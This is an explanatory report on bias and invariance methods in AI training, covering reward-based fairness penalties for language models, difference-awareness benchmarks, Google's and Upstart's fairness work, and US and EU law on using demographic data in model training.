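Let x and x′ be the two versions of a prompt, o and o′ the answers to them, and r(x, o) the reward. *Response matching* penalises differences in next-word probabilities between the two versions, including harmless differences such as pronouns.

*Reward symmetrization* replaces the reward for an answer with

[r(x, o) + r(x′, swap(o))]/2,

where swap(o) exchanges words such as "she" and "he" or "Black" and "white". Fixed rules protect phrases such as "Black Friday". The average does not penalise inequality, so an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5.

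*Reward expectation matching* does penalise inequality. Let μ be the average reward of answers to x, and μ′ the average for x′. The method reduces

(μ − μ′)²/2.

Its gradient is (μ − μ′) × (gradient of μ − gradient of μ′). An update that reduces the loss therefore lowers the higher average and raises the lower one. To apply this within GRPO, Demir and colleagues subtract a correction from each answer's standardised reward:

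α × (average of the other answers to x − average for x′) × (this answer's reward − average of the other answers to x).

The method leaves each answer out of the averages used to correct it, which avoids biasing the estimated gradient. Suppose α = 0.1, the paper's value, and the average rewards are 6 for the male prompt and 4 for the female prompt. An answer to the male prompt with a reward of 8 then loses 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, while an answer to the female prompt with a reward of 6 gains 0.4. The method thus encourages good answers more strongly for the group that is behind and less strongly for the group that is ahead, so part of the gap can close because answers for that group get worse.

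It also assumes that rewards for different prompts are comparable, but reward models learn only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model adds 0.24 to every answer for men, equal average rewards mean that the men's answers are worse by 0.24 on average. The marginal MMD penalty also compares rewards across prompts, so it has the same weakness.

*Transformed reward expectation matching* solves this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. It minimises

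[average r(x, o) − average r(x, swap(o′))]²/2 + [average r(x′, o′) − average r(x′, swap(o))]²/2.

Any constant that the reward model adds for a prompt now cancels out. The method still matches only averages, so two sets of answers could have the same average reward while giving different advice.

### Forced choices and open answers

Demir and colleagues tested forced choices with DiscrimEval and other benchmarks. They had three language models score open answers on the substance of the advice, the abilities it assumed the person had, its tone, and whether it made unnecessary comments about the person's group.

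Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest DiscrimEval gap and the lowest scores for open answers, while the transformed method had the highest open-answer scores. All four methods kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but none restored the starting model's invariance. Reward expectation matching, for example, ended with a much larger DiscrimEval gap than the starting model's. BBQ did not reveal the problem. Ordinary GRPO looked less biased than the starting model on that benchmark, even though its open answers got worse on every measure.

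Response matching worked well on forced choices but poorly on open answers. When a prompt asked for advice on saving money for a white person, a model trained this way wrote that race had no bearing on the goal. When the prompt described a Black person, the model recommended Black-led institutions and warned that Black Americans were underrepresented in retirement savings. When asked about the role of a female "change management executive", it added gender inclusion to the job and praised women's empathy.

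The penalty compares the next word after identical text. A forced choice involves only one such step, but over a long answer, tiny differences at each word can add up. If the two prompts led to different words only 0.5% of the time, two answers of 500 words would still diverge somewhere in about 92% of cases. After that, the texts are no longer identical and can develop in different directions.

The scores for open answers are indirect evidence, because each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine what the model would have written for the other group. The three judges gave identical scores 81% of the time on prompts where the group should not matter, but most scores were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only fair (0.26, where 1 is perfect). Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but not prejudices that the judges share.

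### When the answers should differ

Invariance is sometimes the wrong goal. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated racially diverse images of Nazi soldiers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see this as a failure to distinguish prejudice from legitimate differences. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring groups.

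The eight new benchmarks have 2,000 questions each. In half the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. Four benchmarks are *descriptive*, so facts or laws determine the answer. One question asks whether a shop with a no-headwear rule may forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap or a hijab. The shop may forbid only the cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religion. The other four benchmarks are *normative*, so the answer depends on values. An example is whether an occupation should make more effort to recruit Black people.

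Wang, Phan and colleagues use two measures. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions calling for a distinction in which the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* is

(correct distinctions) / (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated alike).

A model that makes 600 of 1,000 warranted distinctions, plus 300 unwarranted ones, scores 0.60 on difference awareness (600/1,000) and 0.67 on contextual awareness (600/900). GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on these two measures. Among the ten models tested, more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

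Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to also make distinctions where they shouldn't. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models may detect the differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. In its two-stage method, the model first identifies the relevant differences and then decides, which significantly improved results for ten models on four benchmarks.

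Demir and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of prompts, linking the pairs only where the group should not matter. Judges found that this preserved the quality of answers where the group did matter. But on benchmark questions that called for a distinction, the transformed method was less accurate than ordinary GRPO. It kept its accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment, but a model can also achieve that by treating groups alike everywhere. The final DiscrimEval gap was as large as with ordinary GRPO.

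In all this work, someone has to decide which differences are legitimate. Wang, Phan and colleagues had a team member with legal training write the legal questions from American case law, so the answers may be wrong outside the United States. The researchers chose the values behind the normative benchmarks themselves, and they invite users to pick only the benchmarks they agree with. Choi and colleagues let developers choose which attributes a reward model may use.

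Demir and colleagues wrote labelling rules with domain experts, and a language model applied them. It labelled 1,737 pairs as ones where the answer should stay the same, 379 where it should differ, and 466 where either would be acceptable. The researchers call these judgements contestable and are withholding their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting them as the truth.

Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model can't be fair in every context, because each combination of users, tasks and attributes may call for a different standard. An employer can decide that gender should never affect a shortlist, but the company that built the model also has to serve doctors, teachers and people asking for personal advice. Users can also disagree about how the model should answer the same question. Demir and colleagues wanted Black and white people to get the same savings advice. Some Black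 users would find tailored advice patronising, while others might want to hear about Black-led lenders.

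## Deployed systems and the law on using group data

Companies publish little about how they test working models for bias or what happens when they change those models. Relman Colfax, a law firm that spent three years examining one lender's model, says in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) that few if any public documents apply fair-lending tests to real credit models and data. The firm's reports and a 2019 paper from Google describe in unusual detail what companies tried.

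### A fairness penalty at Google

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product's rules. Google acts against every item that scores above a threshold, so a false positive harms a user who followed the rules. Only a small number of users had shared their demographic details. The team could use those details for training and testing but not for scoring new items, which ruled out a separate threshold for each group. The paper doesn't name the product or the characteristics that define its two groups.

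Beutel and colleagues compared each group's false positive rate with that of other users. They also compared these rates among items with similar average ratings from human reviewers, because one group had more borderline items. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of clearly acceptable items and 10% of borderline ones, whoever posted them. If 10% of one group's acceptable items are borderline and 30% of another's are, the groups' overall false positive rates are 1.9% and 3.7%, even though the model treats similar items alike. The adjustment relies on the reviewers being unbiased, as Beutel and colleagues assume they are.

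Their penalty gives the training objective

task loss + λ × |correlation between Ŷ and A among items that follow the rules|.

This is a weak form of class-conditional invariance, because it covers only one of the two labels and compares only averages. If q is the group's share of these items, d the difference in average scores and s the standard deviation of the scores, the correlation is

d√(q(1 − q)) / s,

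which is zero whenever the averages match. On the Dutch census, a penalty on averages had slightly increased the equalized odds gap. At Google it worked much better. The table shows each group's false positive rate divided by that of other users, so 1 means equal rates.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 or 1.37 (the paper gives both) |
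| Neural network with an adversary | 1.04 | Not reported |
| Neural network with a penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Neural network with penalties for both groups | Not reported | 1.11 |

Most of the improvement for Group 1 came from replacing the linear model, before the team added any penalty. The adversary and the correlation penalty did about equally well, but the team preferred the penalty because adversarial training was unstable.

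The result for Group 2 is less encouraging. Beutel and colleagues report that its false positive rate did not fall, so the ratio can have improved only because the rate for other users rose, which is levelling down. The paper gives no figure for overall accuracy and no results from live use. It therefore shows that a penalty can narrow a gap in a production model's test data, but not how the change affected users.

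### Upstart and the cost of a less discriminatory model

Upstart runs a lending platform whose model uses unusual inputs, including applicants' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could disadvantage communities of color. The three organisations appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

Before the testing began, Upstart had changed how it used education. It grouped colleges by their graduates' average income, then adjusted the figures so that colleges where one racial minority predominates had the same average as other colleges. This resembles marginal invariance of one input's mean, but the adjustment depends on the racial makeup of the college's student body, not the applicant's race.

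The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race or sex. However, Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate, the threshold below which the monitor sought an alternative model. The team searched through combinations of inputs and model settings for versions with smaller disparities and similar accuracy. They did not use an invariance penalty, so the results show how reducing a disparity affects a real model's accuracy, but not how invariance training would affect it.

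Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two candidate models, Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's existing model.

| Measure | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

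Both models raised the relative approval rates of Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought that rate to at least 90% for every group tested. The public report omits the error scale and the exact approval rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much accuracy was lost for each gain in approvals. The profit estimates treat the existing model's predictions as correct, which probably exaggerates the losses. The monitor found that all three models overpredicted default, and nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

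The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The two sides then disagreed about how much extra error is acceptable. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts of the data are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on every part. Upstart compares the models part by part and concludes that the alternative is consistently worse. The monitor estimates how much the existing model's average could vary by chance (about 7 points here) and accepts the alternative because 5 is within that range.

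Upstart's comparison is better for detecting a real difference, but it doesn't measure whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's range doesn't measure that directly either, because it shrinks with more test results. The range for Upstart's model was 10 points with five results. With fifteen, it would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have passed.

The monitor had some evidence that small differences may not last. In a simplified experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. But the researchers had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

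Relman Colfax warns that a lender will rarely adopt an alternative model if it insists that the alternative match its existing model's measured accuracy, because it has already optimised the existing model for that measure. Upstart rejected the monitor's standard but accepted nearly all the other recommendations. It also reported deploying its own method based on adversarial debiasing, mainly for when a group's approval rate is below 80% of the comparison group's. The monitor did not validate this method, and the report gives no results for it.

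### How the legal tests compare with invariance

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination, from *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. Relman Colfax's reports describe both tests for lending, as the law stood in 2024. A lender generally may not use race or sex as an input, or a close proxy, meaning an input that predicts repayment solely or largely because it correlates with race or sex.

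Disparate treatment resembles a failure of counterfactual invariance, because the legal test is whether the decision would have been different if the person had been of another race or sex. But that test is narrower than counterfactual fairness. An employer that rejects Anna because she lacks statistics courses has not necessarily treated her differently because of her sex, even if her sex influenced which courses she took.

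Disparate impact has three steps:

1. Does the practice disadvantage a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. Could an alternative serve that need with less disadvantage?

The first step compares selection rates and so resembles demographic parity. If an employer accepts 60% of one group and 30% of another, the ratio is 0.5, below the 0.8 that the federal employment agency, the EEOC, uses as a rule of thumb. The other steps can excuse the gap if it reflects real differences in qualifications, so a perfect predictor could fail the first step and still be lawful. The other steps are therefore closer to class-conditional invariance, although neither requires equal error rates.

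### The federal memo of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the main federal law against employment discrimination. The memo concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects alone and so push them to make decisions based on race. It proposes three limits on claims:

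- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar requirements count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.
- The person suing must show that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- That person must also identify an alternative that has less impact and is equally effective, including in cost.

On this reading, a gap in selection rates matters mainly as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. The third limit is close to Upstart's position. If courts applied that limit to lending, Model 2 would probably fail because its measured error was higher. The memo covers employment, though, and explicitly excludes age discrimination.

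The memo does not bind courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, explains that Title VII and the Supreme Court's precedents remain in force and that workers can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws. On June 30 the EEOC withdrew two documents on voluntary affirmative action, but the withdrawal did not overturn the Supreme Court decisions that allow some such programmes.

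Former EEOC leaders responded that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination. They called disparate impact one of the few legal reasons for employers to check automated systems for unjustified barriers. Employers now have conflicting incentives, because the DOJ memo treats attention to racial outcomes as a legal risk, while private plaintiffs could still sue them for ignoring those outcomes. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), this complicates decisions about whether to keep testing.

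### Whether training with group labels is disparate treatment

An invariance penalty requires the developer to know people's race or sex during training, even if the finished model never receives it. The strongest argument that this is disparate treatment is that a developer who adds a demographic parity penalty wants to change how many people from each group the model selects. In a memo, the Office of Legal Counsel considers even "facially race-neutral actions" to be intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter the racial balance. The memo doesn't discuss algorithms, so applying its reasoning to training is an inference.

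The main argument for allowing group data in training is that the finished model applies one rule to everyone. Two applicants with identical inputs get the same score, whatever their race. The developer also sets the fairness penalty before anyone applies, so it takes nothing away from an identified person. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, by contrast, New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters had done better on it, and particular people lost their chance of promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

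Disparate-impact law also gives employers and lenders a reason to use group data, because finding a less discriminatory alternative requires measuring its effects on each group. Even the memo keeps this part of the test. But a court could allow employers and lenders to measure a disparity while forbidding them to train a model to reduce it.

The argument that a model applies a single rule to everyone is weaker if the model infers the attribute. Lohaus and colleagues found that image classifiers trained for parity often inferred gender and adjusted their decisions accordingly. A court might regard that as using a proxy. The monitor tested each of Upstart's inputs separately, so its tests would not have detected a proxy that the model formed by combining several inputs.

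The legal risk may therefore depend on the type of penalty. If courts followed the memo's reasoning, marginal penalties would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because they directly aim to equalise outcomes between groups. Penalties on counterfactual pairs would be easier to defend, because they train the model to give a person the same answer regardless of race. Class-conditional penalties would fall somewhere between, because they aim for equal error rates but usually change selection rates too. Methods that need the attribute when making a decision, such as fair normalizing flows or separate thresholds, are riskier than any of these because they openly process people differently by group.

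### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, may clarify how discrimination law applies to companies that supply screening tools. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

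In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The ruling lets those claims continue but doesn't establish that the software discriminated. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called that argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the California company to the laws of every other state and country instead, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The state-law and age claims matter because the federal memo covers neither.

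### Sensitive data under EU law

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin but not sex. A developer therefore generally faces a higher legal barrier when training a model to be invariant to race than to gender.

The EU's AI Act now has a specific exception for correcting bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Several conditions apply:

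- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the same result.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The article also extends this possibility to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It took effect with a wider set of amendments on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. In January, Europe's data protection authorities had recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and narrowly defined, the National Law Review reported.

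An invariance penalty seems to match the purpose of Article 4a, since it uses group labels to correct bias. The developer would still have to show that synthetic or anonymised records would not work. Deleting the labels is easiest with methods such as LEACE and KINDER, which need them only during fitting. But if base rates later change, the developer may need new labels to test or retrain the model. Methods that need the attribute for every decision are poorly suited to the article.

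Even when developers may process the data, separate equality laws determine whether the resulting decisions are lawful. The AI Act's requirements for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, do not yet apply. The amendments moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Developers in Europe therefore have a legal route to using racial data to address bias more than a year before many of them must meet these requirements.
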